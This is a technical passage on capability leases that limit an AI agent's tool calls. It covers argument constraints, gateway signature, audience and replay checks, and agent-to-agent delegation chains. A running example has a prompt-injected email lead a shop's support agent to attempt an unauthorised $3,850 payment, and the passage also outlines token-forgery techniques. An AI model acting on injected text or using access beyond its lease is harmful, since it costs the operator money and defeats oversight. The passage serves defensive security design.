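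Even a simple maximum can be coded incorrectly. An early prototype of ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point, naively compared the amount with the ceiling. The test suite included NaN ("not a number"), a value that software uses for undefined results. NaN is never greater than anything, so a check that refuses only amounts greater than the ceiling accepts it. The corrected version requires a finite number between 0 and the ceiling.

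Niyikiza's March 2026 draft had four more types. `pattern` used filename-style wildcards, `regex` used regular expressions, `cel` used short formulas such as `amount < 10000`, and `not` reversed another rule. These types are convenient to write but harder to check. The draft didn't specify a dialect for regular expressions, so two gateways could get different results from the same expression. A crafted argument can also make some expressions run long enough to stall a gateway.

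They also make it hard to tell whether one rule is narrower than another, which a gateway must determine when an agent passes on part of its lease. The March draft seems to have got this wrong. It treated `/data/reports/*` as narrower than `/data/*`, but its asterisk didn't match across a slash, so `/data/*` never covered the files in `/data/reports`. The June draft limits the core types to ones with simple, deterministic rules and leaves the rest to extensions. This is probably better for leases, since an issuer that knows the task can usually list the allowed values.

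### Missing and unexpected arguments

Once a lease constrains one argument of a tool, the draft's closed-world rule applies to the whole call. The gateway must refuse any call that contains an argument the lease doesn't name or omits one that it does.

Suppose the shop's developers add an optional `destination` argument to the refund tool, for customers whose card has expired. Existing leases don't mention it. If the gateway checked only the arguments in the lease, the agent could send a $90 refund for order 4415 to an attacker's account, and every check would pass. Under the closed-world rule, the gateway rejects the call because `destination` isn't in the lease.

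Leaving an argument out can be just as dangerous. Some payment systems treat a refund request with no amount as a request for a full refund. If the gateway applied the $100 limit only when it found an amount, the agent could refund an $800 order in full by omitting the amount.

The drawback of the rule is that a lease must either require an argument or forbid it, so no argument can be optional. If the agent only sometimes needs to add a note, either it has to send one every time or the issuer has to write two leases. The tool also fills in its default value for any forbidden argument, so the issuer needs to know the defaults.

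An empty rule set (`{}`) turns off the closed-world rule and permits the tool with any arguments, so deleting the last constraint from a lease takes it from strict to unlimited. A program that builds leases should not write `{}` unless someone explicitly asks for it.

### A lease that is too wide and one that is too narrow

These rules for the refund tool look careful, but they allow far too much:

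```json
"urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2": {
  "order_id": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
  "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "max": 100 },
  "currency": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
  "reason": { "constraint_type": "wildcard" }
}
```

The agent can refund any order in the shop's history. It can also choose the currency, and 100 Kuwaiti dinars is more than $300. According to Mellafe Zuvic, the public Stripe toolkit forwards both the currency and the amount the model chooses. There is no minimum, so an amount of −50 passes, and the result depends on how the payment system treats a negative refund. If the shop includes the refund reason in its email to the customer, the agent could put another customer's address in that field.

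The next version errs in the other direction:

```json
"urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2": {
  "order_id": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 4412 },
  "amount": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 60 },
  "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "USD" }
}
```

If the agent finds that only part of order 4412 was damaged and $45 is the right refund, it needs a new lease. Under the current lease, no refund of any amount can succeed, because the tool requires a reason and the lease forbids that argument by not naming it. An attacker gains nothing directly from this mistake, but a developer with angry customers waiting may well fix it by replacing the rules with `{}`.

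### Tool names, paths and web addresses

The meaning of a limit depends on the tool's definition. Suppose version 1 of the refund tool counts in cents, so a maximum of 10000 means $100. If version 2 counts in dollars, the same lease allows $10,000. Including the version in the tool's name prevents this, because the gateway compares names as exact strings and a lease for version 1 won't match version 2.

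Niyikiza's March draft recommended putting a version or a content hash in the tool's name. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the tool's definition, so it changes when the definition does, even if nobody raises the version number. The June draft's rules for tool names no longer include this advice, but it still seems worth following. Neither method detects a change in the tool's code if the definition stays the same.

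Paths need different treatment because many strings can lead to the same file. Suppose an agent may read files under `/refunds`. The path `/refunds/../payroll/june.csv` starts with the right characters, but `..` means "go up one folder", so the file is in payroll. The gateway has to resolve the path first and then compare it folder by folder. The example path rule in the March draft resolved the path but only required the result to begin with the permitted folder's path, which would also admit `/refunds-archive/2019.csv`. The June version corrects this by requiring the path to be the permitted folder or lie beneath it.

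Web addresses have the same problem. A computer's usual address for itself is 127.0.0.1, but software may also accept 2130706433 or 0x7f000001 for it, and a rule that blocks only the first form misses the others. The March draft's example rule for web addresses converts all such forms first. It then blocks private addresses, addresses that lead back to the same machine, and cloud metadata addresses, where a program can often obtain credentials. Rules for paths and addresses are extensions, and a gateway that doesn't support an extension has to deny the call.

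The gateway and the tool must also resolve each call to the same resource. A file in `/refunds` may be a link to one in `/payroll`, or a domain may point to a different machine when the tool looks it up a moment later. Niyikiza makes the tool responsible for resolving the call to the correct resource. If the issuer knows which files the task needs, it can avoid much of this problem by giving each file an identifier and listing the identifiers in a `one_of` rule.

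### What AgentCap and the OAuth agent profile include

AgentCap's token has thirteen fields. They identify the token, agent, session, declared intent, action and resource. They also record the trust score at issue, the issue and expiry times, the call budget, the prerequisites, the forbidden-combination groups and an entry in the audit log. Most of these values come directly from the policy. For example, the `send_money` rule supplies the action `write`, the resource `bank_account/transfers`, the budget and the lifetime.

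The rule's `bound_params` line protects the recipient, but the token has no equivalent. The policy engine checks where the recipient came from, then signs a token that allows one write to bank transfers without specifying the recipient or amount. The recipient is therefore protected only if AgentCap's wrapper, the program that submits the agent's calls, forwards the same call that the engine approved. This is consistent with Suresh and Gao's design, which treats the wrapper as trusted. If the agent's own program carries the token, the token needs to include the recipient.

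AgentCap's policy language has no way to set a maximum amount. Adding the amount to `bound_params` wouldn't solve this, because the engine would accept $6,000 if that figure appeared in the user's instruction for some other purpose.

*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds claims about the task and about human oversight to an OAuth token. The task claim can hold an identifier, a purpose, the sensitivity of the data and the person who created the task. The oversight claim lists actions that need a person's approval, which the server must not complete automatically when the agent attempts them. The agent can't edit the list because the issuer signed it. The list names whole actions, however, so requiring approval only for refunds above $50 would mean splitting the refund tool into two actions. The profile doesn't define how the approval takes place.

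The purpose is much harder to enforce than the limits on individual actions. The server must check that each request is consistent with the purpose, but the profile gives no method for comparing a call with a phrase. For privacy, Cruz also advises using a broad category such as `research`, which leaves even less to compare. The purpose will still help someone reading the logs.

The profile's standard constraints include request rates, domains, data sizes and regions, but not amounts of money. Its hourly limit resets at the start of each clock hour, so with a limit of five refunds, a one-hour lease that starts at 10:30 allows ten, five before 11:00 and five after. The domain rule lets `subdomain.example.org` match `example.org`, but a check that compares only the final characters will also admit `badexample.org`. If two entries cover the same action, the profile allows either to authorise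 it but also directs the server to use the first match, so an issuer should write only one entry for each action.

| | AgentCap | Cruz | Niyikiza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | One action on one resource | List of actions | List of tools |
| Argument values | Not in the token | Some standard limits, such as domains | A rule for each argument |
| Number of calls | Budget | Rate per minute, hour or day | No limit |
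| Purpose | Intent from a fixed list | Task, purpose and data sensitivity | No claim |
| Human approval | No field | List of actions | No common claim |
| Forbidden combinations | Groups | No claim | No claim |

None of the three formats can express the whole refund lease, which needs Niyikiza's rules for the order and amount as well as AgentCap's budget. The oversight claim comes from Cruz's draft, which expired in August 2026, so a team that wants the claim would have to maintain that part itself.

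### Who may write the limits

Operators can write the limits by hand. To test AgentCap, Suresh and Gao used the tools' schemas and the descriptions of the users' tasks to write a policy for each group of tasks, and froze each policy before running any attacks. Nothing the agent reads can change such a policy. But an operator can't know in advance which orders will arrive broken. In practice the operator writes a template, such as "refunds of up to $100 on the orders in the ticket", and the issuer fills in the order numbers.

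A model can also infer the limits from the task. In Progent, a 2025 system, the model that runs the agent generates the policy at run time. Suresh and Gao found that these policies often allowed only the values that the model had anticipated, which blocked legitimate calls and left more tasks unfinished. In the shop, a model given "refund the broken vase, $60" will probably allow exactly $60, before anyone knows that half the order arrived intact. MiniScope, another 2025 system, also ties permissions to the task.

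Mellafe Zuvic objects that letting a model define its own scope is circular, because the injected text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the scope. If the attacker's email causes the model to treat a transfer of $3,850 as part of the task, the model will write a lease that permits the transfer. Mellafe Zuvic therefore allows no model output into the policy at any stage, including offline drafting.

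The model can write the limits before it reads anything untrusted. An email can't influence a lease that the issuer signed before the agent opened the email. This works when the user's instruction contains the details, but it fails for "deal with this morning's complaints", because the model has to read the complaints to find out which orders they concern.

It is better to let a model narrow the limits but never widen them, as in the design by Zheng and colleagues, where ordinary code checks the model's draft. If the outer limit is five refunds of $100 on eleven orders, an attacker with full control of the draft still can't get more than that, and could have tried for as much without a model involved. A corrupted draft can still block legitimate refunds, and the outer limit is useful only if it is tight enough.

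A person can also confirm the rules if there are few enough requests to read. Suresh and Gao note that the ClawGuard system requires this confirmation.

The objection seems to rule out a design in which the model's draft is the only limit, but the ban on offline drafting looks too strict. A model can draft a policy from the tools' definitions, and an engineer can read and test it before any attacker's email arrives. The engineer should still check definitions from outside suppliers, since these can also contain injected text. Spending limits and lists of approved payees should come from the operator's own records in any case.

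### Resources that the agent acquires during the task

The issuer can list only resources that exist when the lease is written. Suppose the lease lets the support agent open a courier account to print return labels. The courier returns an API key that can also be used to order collections at the shop's expense, and the key will still work after the lease expires at 11:00.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud machine. The price, order and delivery are correct, so every check on the purchase passes, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. A spending limit doesn't help when the resource is free, as when an agent allowed one helper signs up four free ones under different names. A refund may return the money but leave the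 credential working.

The proposed remedy is to authorise the purchase of a resource separately from its use. A trusted component called a broker receives the new resource and keeps it in quarantine, where the agent can't use it. A second program reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do, regardless of what the agent ordered. The system then checks those powers, together with everything else the task has acquired, against the task's limits, which can also forbid combinations such as reading sensitive data and publishing. If the resource passes, the agent gets a handle that works only through the broker, and the agent never sees the credential. If the provider's records are missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine.

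Zhu and Wang's reference model accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events in their tests and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further cases, their prototype connected MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang designed these cases themselves, and their method needs a program for each provider to translate that provider's settings into powers. A shop without such a broker can leave account-creating tools out of the lease and have an employee open the courier account.

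## Verifying a lease when an agent presents it

At 10:12 the support agent decides to refund $60 on order 4412. Its program sends the gateway the tool call, the lease and a proof, which is a short message the program has just signed with the agent's private key. Under Niyikiza's June 2026 draft, the gateway can verify the lease using only these and its own configuration, which supplies the trust anchors, the gateway's address and a few limits.

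The draft's algorithm verifies chains of leases. An agent that uses its own lease presents a chain of one, so the gateway has no linked leases to compare. Those comparisons also check that each later lease has its required claims, so the draft requires the gateway to check separately that the first lease has them. Otherwise, a lease with no identifier could match a proof that refers to no identifier, because many programming languages treat two missing values as equal.

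The gateway denies the call at the first check that fails, and it runs every check again on the next call. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) likewise advises servers to revalidate ordinary access tokens on each call instead of caching a decision.

### Size, algorithm and signature

The gateway checks the lease's size first because an attacker can send a huge token without a key. The draft recommends a limit of 64 KB per lease. A typical lease is 1 to 4 KB, so most gateways could set the limit much lower.

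Next, the gateway reads the token's header, where the `alg` field states the signature algorithm. Whoever made the token wrote this field, so the gateway can't rely on it to choose how to verify the signature. In the simplest attack, the attacker writes `none`, which means the token has no signature, and a badly written library accepts the token. A subtler attack uses HS256, an algorithm in which the same secret makes and checks a signature. The gateway's trust anchor is a public key, which anyone may know. If the attacker writes HS256 and the library uses the public key as the secret, the attacker can forge any lease.

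The gateway avoids both attacks by accepting only algorithms on a permitted list and checking that the stated algorithm suits the type of key. The draft recommends ten algorithms, none of which uses a shared secret. The shop's issuer signs only with Ed25519, which appears in the header as `EdDSA`, so the shop's gateway should permit only `EdDSA`.

The gateway then verifies the signature against a trust anchor from its configuration. It must not use a key embedded in the token or fetched from a web address in the token, since an attacker could supply either. A valid signature rules out a forged or altered lease.

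The gateway parses the claims only after verifying the signature. The signature covers the encoded text as it arrived, so the gateway can check it without parsing the claims. This order ensures that only text from a trusted issuer reaches the full parser, since an attacker can write JSON that exhausts a parser's memory, for example by nesting brackets a hundred thousand deep. It also keeps the rest of the gateway's code from acting on unsigned claims. The draft makes one exception, which lets the gateway extract the lease's identifier before checking the signature to look for duplicates in a chain.

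### Issuer

The draft requires the `iss` claim to be a URI, a standard form of identifier, but its algorithm doesn't compare the claim with the key that verified the signature. This hardly matters with a single trust anchor. But suppose the shop also trusts a courier company's issuer so that the courier's agents can update deliveries. The courier's issuer could sign a lease that has the shop's name in `iss` and permits refunds, and the signature would verify.

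The gateway should therefore store an issuer name with each trust anchor and deny a lease whose `iss` does not match that name. It should also store the tools that each issuer may grant, because the name check alone would still let the courier issue refund leases under its own name.

### The Entra actor-token flaw

Microsoft had a much larger failure of this kind in 2025. Its Entra ID service manages accounts and sign-in for organisations, each of which has a separate area called a tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how a token from one tenant gave access to almost any other.

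Microsoft's services used "actor tokens" to act for users in the background. The mail service Exchange, for example, obtained a signed actor token and put it inside a second token that identified the user. By design, the second token was unsigned (its algorithm was `none`), so anyone with an actor token could choose which user to impersonate for the next 24 hours.

Mollema obtained an actor token in a lab tenant, changed the tenant in the outer token to another test tenant, and sent it to Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra ID. Mollema expected a refusal, but the interface replied that the user didn't exist in that tenant, which meant it had accepted the token. When Mollema supplied a real user's identifier, the interface returned the data.

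The actor token had a genuine signature and had not expired. Its issuer and audience claims both contained the lab tenant's identifier. The interface could have detected the mismatch by comparing that identifier with the tenant in the request, but it didn't. A signature on the outer token would not have been enough either, because a genuine service in one tenant still should not act in another.

An attacker could have impersonated a Global Admin, the role with full control of a tenant, in any tenant except probably those in separate national clouds. The attacker needed a user's identifier, but Microsoft assigned these in sequence, and Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. Reading data this way left no log. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-55241 in September.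 Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records.

Suppose a software company runs support agents for 200 shops, and one issuer signs all their capability leases. An agent presents one shop's refund lease, for orders 4410 to 4420, to another shop's gateway. The signature and issuer are correct, the tool has the same name, and the second shop also has an order 4412, from a different customer. Unless something in the lease identifies the shop it was issued for, the gateway will allow a refund on that order.

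### Intended recipient

A JWT's intended recipient is usually listed in its audience claim, `aud`. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification of 28 July, requires a server to validate that each access token was issued for it. The client must name the server in a `resource` parameter when requesting the token, so that the issuer can include that name in the token. The companion page, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), requires servers to reject tokens that don't list them in the audience claim "or otherwise verify that they are the intended recipient".

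Checking a token's audience prevents an attack that Dissanayaka describes. An agent sends its token to a malicious server, which presents it to a second server that trusts the same issuer. If the second server doesn't check the audience, it treats the malicious server as the agent. The specification also forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to another service, so the server must obtain its own token for that service.

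Niyikiza's draft has no audience field in its table of common claims for leases, and the March version had none either. The June revision added an optional audience field, `aat_aud`, but put it in the proof. AgentCap's token also has no audience field.

The two documents govern different credentials, so they don't contradict each other. The Model Context Protocol requires an access token in the `Authorization` header of every request. This is a bearer token, so anyone who has it can use it. The draft says a lease isn't a bearer token, but it doesn't define how to send one. If a shop uses both, an ordinary access token would probably go in the header, and the lease and proof in the body. The server must check the access token's audience, but the draft doesn't require it to check who the lease was for. An agent with valid access tokens for two shops' servers could still present one shop's lease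 to the other.

The `aat_aud` field doesn't prevent this, because the agent's own software writes it. It does stop somebody who intercepts a proof from using it at a different gateway. To stop the agent itself from using the lease in the wrong place, the issuer has to write the recipient into the lease. The shop should therefore add a line such as:

```json
"aud": "https://refunds.shop.example"
```

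A gateway that implements only the draft will ignore this line, as it ignores the call budget. The shop therefore has to configure the gateway to require the line, and confirm that the gateway rejects a lease for another address.

Every gateway that follows the draft already checks the tool name, which can also give the issuer some protection. If each shop's refund tool has a different name, such as `urn:example:shop-17:issue_refund:v2`, a lease from another shop fails this check. But if a shop's test and production servers use the same tool name, a lease for one also passes the check on the other. A separate signing key for each shop would work too, but would mean managing 200 keys. The explicit claim seems best where the operator controls the gateway, and distinct tool names are a sensible addition either way.

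### Measurements of deployed servers

Many servers don't check a lease's audience at all, because authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers through two security search engines. About 41% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone query more than 5,000 of a company's customer records.

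*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July had no OAuth. In the earlier study, about 70% of servers had no OAuth, including those that used fixed keys. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the gap doesn't show that security got worse between them.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. They chose servers they could register with automatically and test from outside, so the result may not hold for servers behind company access controls. The flaws concern registration and login. For example, some authorisation servers let anyone anonymously register a client with any return address. If an attacker does this and a user approves the login, the authorisation code goes to the attacker. The attacker can often exchange the code for a genuine token with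 a valid signature, the right audience and a future expiry, which no check at the gateway would catch.

The nine flaw types that Zhou and colleagues looked for don't include accepting a token meant for another server. Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, so it doesn't show how the rest check their tokens. It is therefore unclear how often servers skip the audience check, and an operator has to test for it.

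### Issue and expiry times

The gateway denies the call unless the lease's expiry time is later than the gateway's current time. The refund lease expires at 11:00:00, so a call at exactly 11:00:00 fails. The draft allows no tolerance, but a general JWT library may add some, so developers should check that setting.

The issuer's clock may be slightly ahead, so the draft recommends accepting a lease with an issue time up to 30 seconds in the future. If the issuer's clock is two minutes fast, the gateway refuses each new lease for its first 90 seconds, which is annoying but safe. A slow clock at the gateway is worse, because the gateway keeps accepting leases after they have expired. Clock errors matter more for short leases. A gateway whose clock is 30 seconds fast would reject every one of AgentCap's 30-second money-transfer tokens.

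The gateway also checks that the expiry is later than the issue time and that the lease lasts no longer than a set maximum. The draft's suggested upper bound of 90 days is far too long for an organization whose leases last an hour. With a one-hour maximum, the gateway would reject a lease whose issuer mistakenly wrote the expiry in milliseconds. Without a maximum, it would read that number as seconds and keep the lease valid for more than 50,000 years.

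### Holder key, tool and arguments

The `cnf` claim must contain the holder's public key, which the gateway needs to check the proof. If the claim is missing, badly written code might skip the check altogether. The gateway must also deny a lease that contains the private key, because anyone who read the lease could sign as the agent. An issuer could include the private key by accident if its software saves the whole key pair.

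The gateway compares the tool name in the call with the names in the lease, character by character. It must not ignore case or convert one spelling to another, because the server may treat the two spellings as different tools. If the gateway takes the name from the HTTP header, it must also check that the body contains the same name. Otherwise an attacker who controls the request could put the refund tool, which the lease allows, in the header and the payment tool, which it doesn't, in the body.

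The gateway next checks the arguments, including their types, against the closed-world rule and the constraints in the lease. The refund lease lists order numbers as numbers, so a call that passes the string `"4412"` fails. Correcting the program that sends the call is safer than having the gateway convert the value, because the gateway and the refund tool could convert an unusual value differently.

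### Proof of possession

So far, a stolen copy of the lease would pass every check. Leases can leak fairly easily, because tokens in agent systems pass through model context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can read them. The proof makes a stolen lease useless on its own. For the $60 refund, the agent's program signs this message:

```json
{
  "jti": "5b8f0c1e-7a42-4d19-9c36-e2a1f4d07b83",
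  "iat": 1796119920,
  "aat_id": "01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9b41-5f0d8e6a7b21",
  "aat_tool": "urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2",
  "aat_aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "hta": {
    "order_id": 4412, "amount": 60,
    "currency": "USD", "reason": "damaged_item"
  }
}
```

The first field is a new random identifier for this proof, and the second is the time, 10:12:00. The `aat_id` field repeats the lease's identifier, and `hta` contains the arguments.

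The gateway applies its list of permitted algorithms again, then verifies the proof's signature with the public key from the lease. It must verify the lease first, because otherwise an attacker could forge a lease containing their own key and sign a valid proof. The gateway then compares the lease identifier, recipient, tool and arguments in the proof with the request. If someone between the agent and the gateway changes the amount from 60 to 100, the lease would still allow the call, but the arguments would no longer match the proof.

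The same arguments can be valid JSON in many forms. One program may put the order number first and another the amount, and 60 and 60.0 are the same number. Both sides therefore convert the arguments to a canonical form, under a standard called JCS, before they sign or compare them. The refund's arguments become:

```json
{"amount":60,"currency":"USD","order_id":4412,"reason":"damaged_item"}
```

Long numeric identifiers should also be stored as strings, because JCS treats numbers as double-precision floating-point values. These can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion, so two different order numbers of that size could get the same canonical form.

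The gateway should forward the arguments it has checked, not the original text. If the original contains `amount` twice, first as 60 and then as 3850, a lenient gateway might read the first value and the refund tool the second.

The proof shows that software with the agent's key made this call, but not that anyone at the shop wanted it. The agent's program would also sign a valid proof for the undeserved $90 refund.

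In AgentCap, Suresh and Gao's token names an agent instead of a public key, and the gateway guards against theft by checking the identity of the agent that presents it. They assume the wrapper and the connection can be trusted, so a thief would first have to get past those. A company whose agents run on other companies' machines can't make that assumption and should use proofs.

### Replayed proofs

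An attacker who copies both the lease and the proof can resend the whole request. Niyikiza's draft limits this by requiring the proof's timestamp to be within about 30 seconds of the gateway's clock, in either direction. A copied proof therefore works for 30 seconds if the clocks are accurate, or for a minute if the agent's clock is 30 seconds fast. The draft recommends a tolerance of 5 to 10 seconds on cloud machines with synchronised clocks, and advises against anything above 60 seconds.

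Suppose a debugging log records the support agent's requests, and someone who can see the log resends one 20 seconds later. If the request was to look up the delivery status of order 4412, the gateway sends the status again and nothing changes. If it was the $60 refund, the customer gets another $60. With a budget of five calls, four quick copies would bring the total to $300.

The draft therefore allows the gateway to rely on the timestamp alone only for reads that are harmless to repeat. For payments, deletions and anything else with side effects, the gateway must also record the identifier of each proof it accepts and deny any proof whose identifier is already recorded.

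Some reads need the record too, because the reply to a resent request goes to whoever resent it. A person with access to the log could resend an address lookup and obtain a customer's address, even though the lookup changes nothing. The draft's test is whether running the call twice does any harm, but the shop should also consider who would see the second answer.

The record can be small. The gateway needs to keep an identifier only until the proof's timestamp is too old, which is at most a minute. At 100 refund calls a second, that is about 6,000 identifiers. Some details still matter:

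- The gateway should look up and store the identifier in a single step, because two copies may arrive at the same moment.
- It should do this after all the other checks, so that a request that fails them can't use up a valid identifier.
- If several gateways accept the same lease, they have to share the record. Alternatively, each can have its own address and require that address in `aat_aud`.
- A gateway that loses its record in a restart should refuse refunds for a minute, by which time every earlier proof is too old.

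The gateway has to record the proof's identifier as used, rather than the lease's. The same lease covers five refunds, so recording its identifier as used would make the gateway block the second refund.

The record doesn't prevent every duplicate refund. Suppose the payment system makes the $60 refund but its reply gets lost. The agent's program gets an error and tries again with a new proof and a new identifier, so the gateway accepts the request. The payment system has to detect the repeat itself, for example by checking a reference number that stays the same across attempts. The draft recommends this kind of application-level protection for high-value operations.

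### Two calls through every check

At 10:20 the agent reads the attacker's email, and the issuer refuses its request for a payment lease. At 10:21 the agent tries to send the $3,850 anyway, using the refund lease. The table compares this call with the earlier refund, assuming that the shop has added the audience claim:

| Check | $60 refund on order 4412, at 10:12 | $3,850 payment, at 10:21 |
|---|---|---|
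| Size | About 1 KB: passes | Same lease: passes |
| Algorithm | `EdDSA`, which suits the key: passes | Passes |
| Signature | Verifies against the shop's trust anchor: passes | Passes |
| Issuer | The name stored with that key: passes | Passes |
| Intended recipient | This gateway's address: passes | Passes |
| Times | Issued at 10:00, expires at 11:00: passes | Passes |
| Holder key | A public key only: passes | Passes |
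| Tool name | `urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2` is in the lease: passes | `urn:example:shop:send_payment:v1` is not in the lease: **denied** |
| Argument values | Order on the list, amount above 0 and up to 100, currency and reason match: passes | Not reached |
| Proof | Signature, lease, recipient, tool, arguments and time match: passes | Not reached |
| Proof identifier | Not in the record; the gateway adds it: passes | Not reached |

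The gateway still has to confirm that calls remain in the budget and that nobody has revoked the lease. Then it forwards the refund.

The payment passes seven checks because the lease is genuine and the right agent is using it. The proof would also have passed, since the agent's program signs whatever call the model proposes. Only the limits the issuer wrote into the lease distinguish the two calls.

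The gateway's reply can affect what the agent does next. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server returns status 401 for an invalid or expired token and 403 when the token is valid but doesn't cover the request. With a 403, the server should also name the scope the request needs, and a client acting for a user should try to get a new token that includes it. A program that treats leases the same way would respond to the failed payment by asking the issuer for permission to make it. The shop's issuer will refuse, as it did at 10:20. An issuer that approved such requests automatically would undo the gateway's denial within seconds.

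## Verifying a lease passed from one agent to another

The refund lease sets both delegation fields to 0, so the support agent has to make every refund itself. Suppose the shop adds a payment agent to carry out refunds, and the issuer sets `del_max_depth` to 1 so that the support agent can pass on part of its lease. At 10:02 the support agent asks the payment agent to refund $38.50 on order 4417.

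The payment agent needs permission to make this refund. If the support agent shared its own lease and private key, the payment agent could refund any of the eleven orders, up to $100 each, until 11:00. If the payment agent had a standing permission of its own, then, like Hardy's compiler, it would use its own authority on whatever order another agent named. The support agent can instead derive a new lease that permits no more than its own, which is called attenuation. The new lease covers only order 4417, for at most $38.50, until 10:10. The gateway then has to verify that this lease was derived from one the issuer signed, and that nobody expanded its permissions along the way.

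### Asking the issuer at every step

The established method is OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, January 2020). The support agent's program sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the payment agent. The server applies its policy and signs a new token, which can record who has been involved:

```json
"act": { "sub": "payment-agent", "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } }
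```

The outer name is the current actor, and the inner name is an earlier one. Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that under the standard, the inner names only record history. A recipient decides access from the current actor and the token's top-level claims. The new token doesn't include the support agent's limits, so the gateway can't check that the payment agent received less authority and has to trust the server's comparison.

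Within one company, that trust is usually reasonable. Because every handover goes through the server, it can refuse forbidden combinations of permissions or a handover for a task that the manager has cancelled. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses this approach with a dedicated Delegation Server. However, every handover requires a network request, and agents can't hand over leases while the server is down.

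With offline derivation, the support agent's program signs the narrower lease itself, and the gateway checks the whole delegation chain without contacting anyone. This is fast, but the issuer isn't notified of the new lease, which weakens any rule that depends on the issuer tracking what a session contains. For example, an issuer that applies the three-property rule of Parkinson and colleagues would have no record that another agent had joined the session.

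### Macaroons and Biscuit

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, allow offline derivation with keyed hashes. A keyed hash (HMAC) turns a secret key and a text into a short tag, and nobody can work back from the tag to the key. The issuer and the gateway share a secret key K:

```
t0 = HMAC(K,  "lease 7b21")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "order = 4417")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "amount <= 38.50")
```

The issuer gives the support agent the identifier and t0. The support agent adds two restrictions, called caveats, using each tag as the key for the next. It then sends the payment agent the identifier, both caveats and t2, but not t0 or t1. The payment agent can add a caveat of its own, but it can't remove the limit on the amount without t1. The gateway starts from K, recomputes the tags, and checks the call against every caveat.

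The weakness is that every gateway needs K, and anyone with K can create any macaroon. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) notes that this makes every verifier a potential forger. A shop might accept this risk for its own gateway, but it wouldn't want to give K to a courier company.

Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures instead. A token is a series of signed blocks, and each block contains the public key that verifies the next one. The gateway needs only the issuer's public key, which can't be used to forge tokens. Restrictions are written in Datalog, a logic language, as rules such as `check if budget($b), $b <= 50;`. The gateway allows a call only if it passes the checks in every block.

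In both formats the restrictions accumulate, so nobody has to decide whether a new restriction is narrower than an old one. In Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens, each lease instead contains a complete set of limits, and the gateway tests the call only against the last lease in the chain. The gateway therefore has to compare each lease with the one before it to confirm that the new limits are no broader. But it needs no logic engine, and anyone holding the chain can check the chain before a call is made.

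### The six invariants

The lease that the support agent derives at 10:02 looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:jwk-thumbprint:sha-256:SUPPORT-KEY-HASH",
  "jti": "01a2310d-d5c0-7a18-8f26-c41d90b7e352",
  "iat": 1796119320,
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "cnf": {
    "jwk": { "kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "x": "PAYMENT-AGENT-PUBLIC-KEY" }
  },
  "del_depth": 1,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
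  "par_hash": "HASH-OF-THE-SUPPORT-AGENT'S-LEASE",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
      "tools": {
        "urn:example:shop:issue_refund:v2": {
          "order_id": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": 4417 },
          "amount": {
            "constraint_type": "range",
            "min": 0, "min_inclusive": false, "max": 38.5
          },
          "currency": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "USD" },
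          "reason": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "damaged_item" }
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

At 10:04 the payment agent's program sends the gateway the refund call, both leases and a fresh proof. The gateway verifies the support agent's lease against its trust anchor, as it would for any single lease. It then checks six conditions, which Niyikiza calls invariants, on the step from that lease (the parent) to the new one (the child):

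1. Signer: the child's signature must verify under the public key in the parent's `cnf` claim, and the child's `iss` must contain a hash of the same key. Only the support agent could have signed this child.
2. Depth: the child's `del_depth` must be exactly one more than the parent's and no higher than either lease's `del_max_depth`. A child can lower that maximum but not raise it. Here both numbers are 1, so the payment agent can't pass the lease on.
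3. Lifetime: the child can't expire after its parent or have an earlier issue time. It runs from 10:02 to 10:10, inside the parent's hour.
4. Capability: the child can include only tools that the parent includes, and each limit must be at least as strict as the parent's.
5. Link to the parent: `par_hash` must equal the SHA-256 hash of the exact text that the issuer signed in the parent.
6. Possession: the proof must verify under the key in the last lease, which is the payment agent's.

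The hash linking the child lease to its parent is needed even after the signature check, because the signature alone doesn't show which lease the child came from. The support agent might hold two leases for the same orders, from two tickets, and derive the child from one of them. Without the hash, the payment agent could present the child under the other lease. It would gain no extra tools or money, but if the manager had cancelled the original ticket, the child would appear to belong to the ticket that was still open.

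All six conditions hold for this chain, and the call is within the child's limits, so the gateway can allow the refund once it has checked the budget and revocation. The request can still fail if the chain is sent in a header, because two or more leases together often exceed the 4 to 8 KB that many web servers allow for headers. Niyikiza therefore recommends sending chains in the request body.

### Deciding which of two limits is stricter

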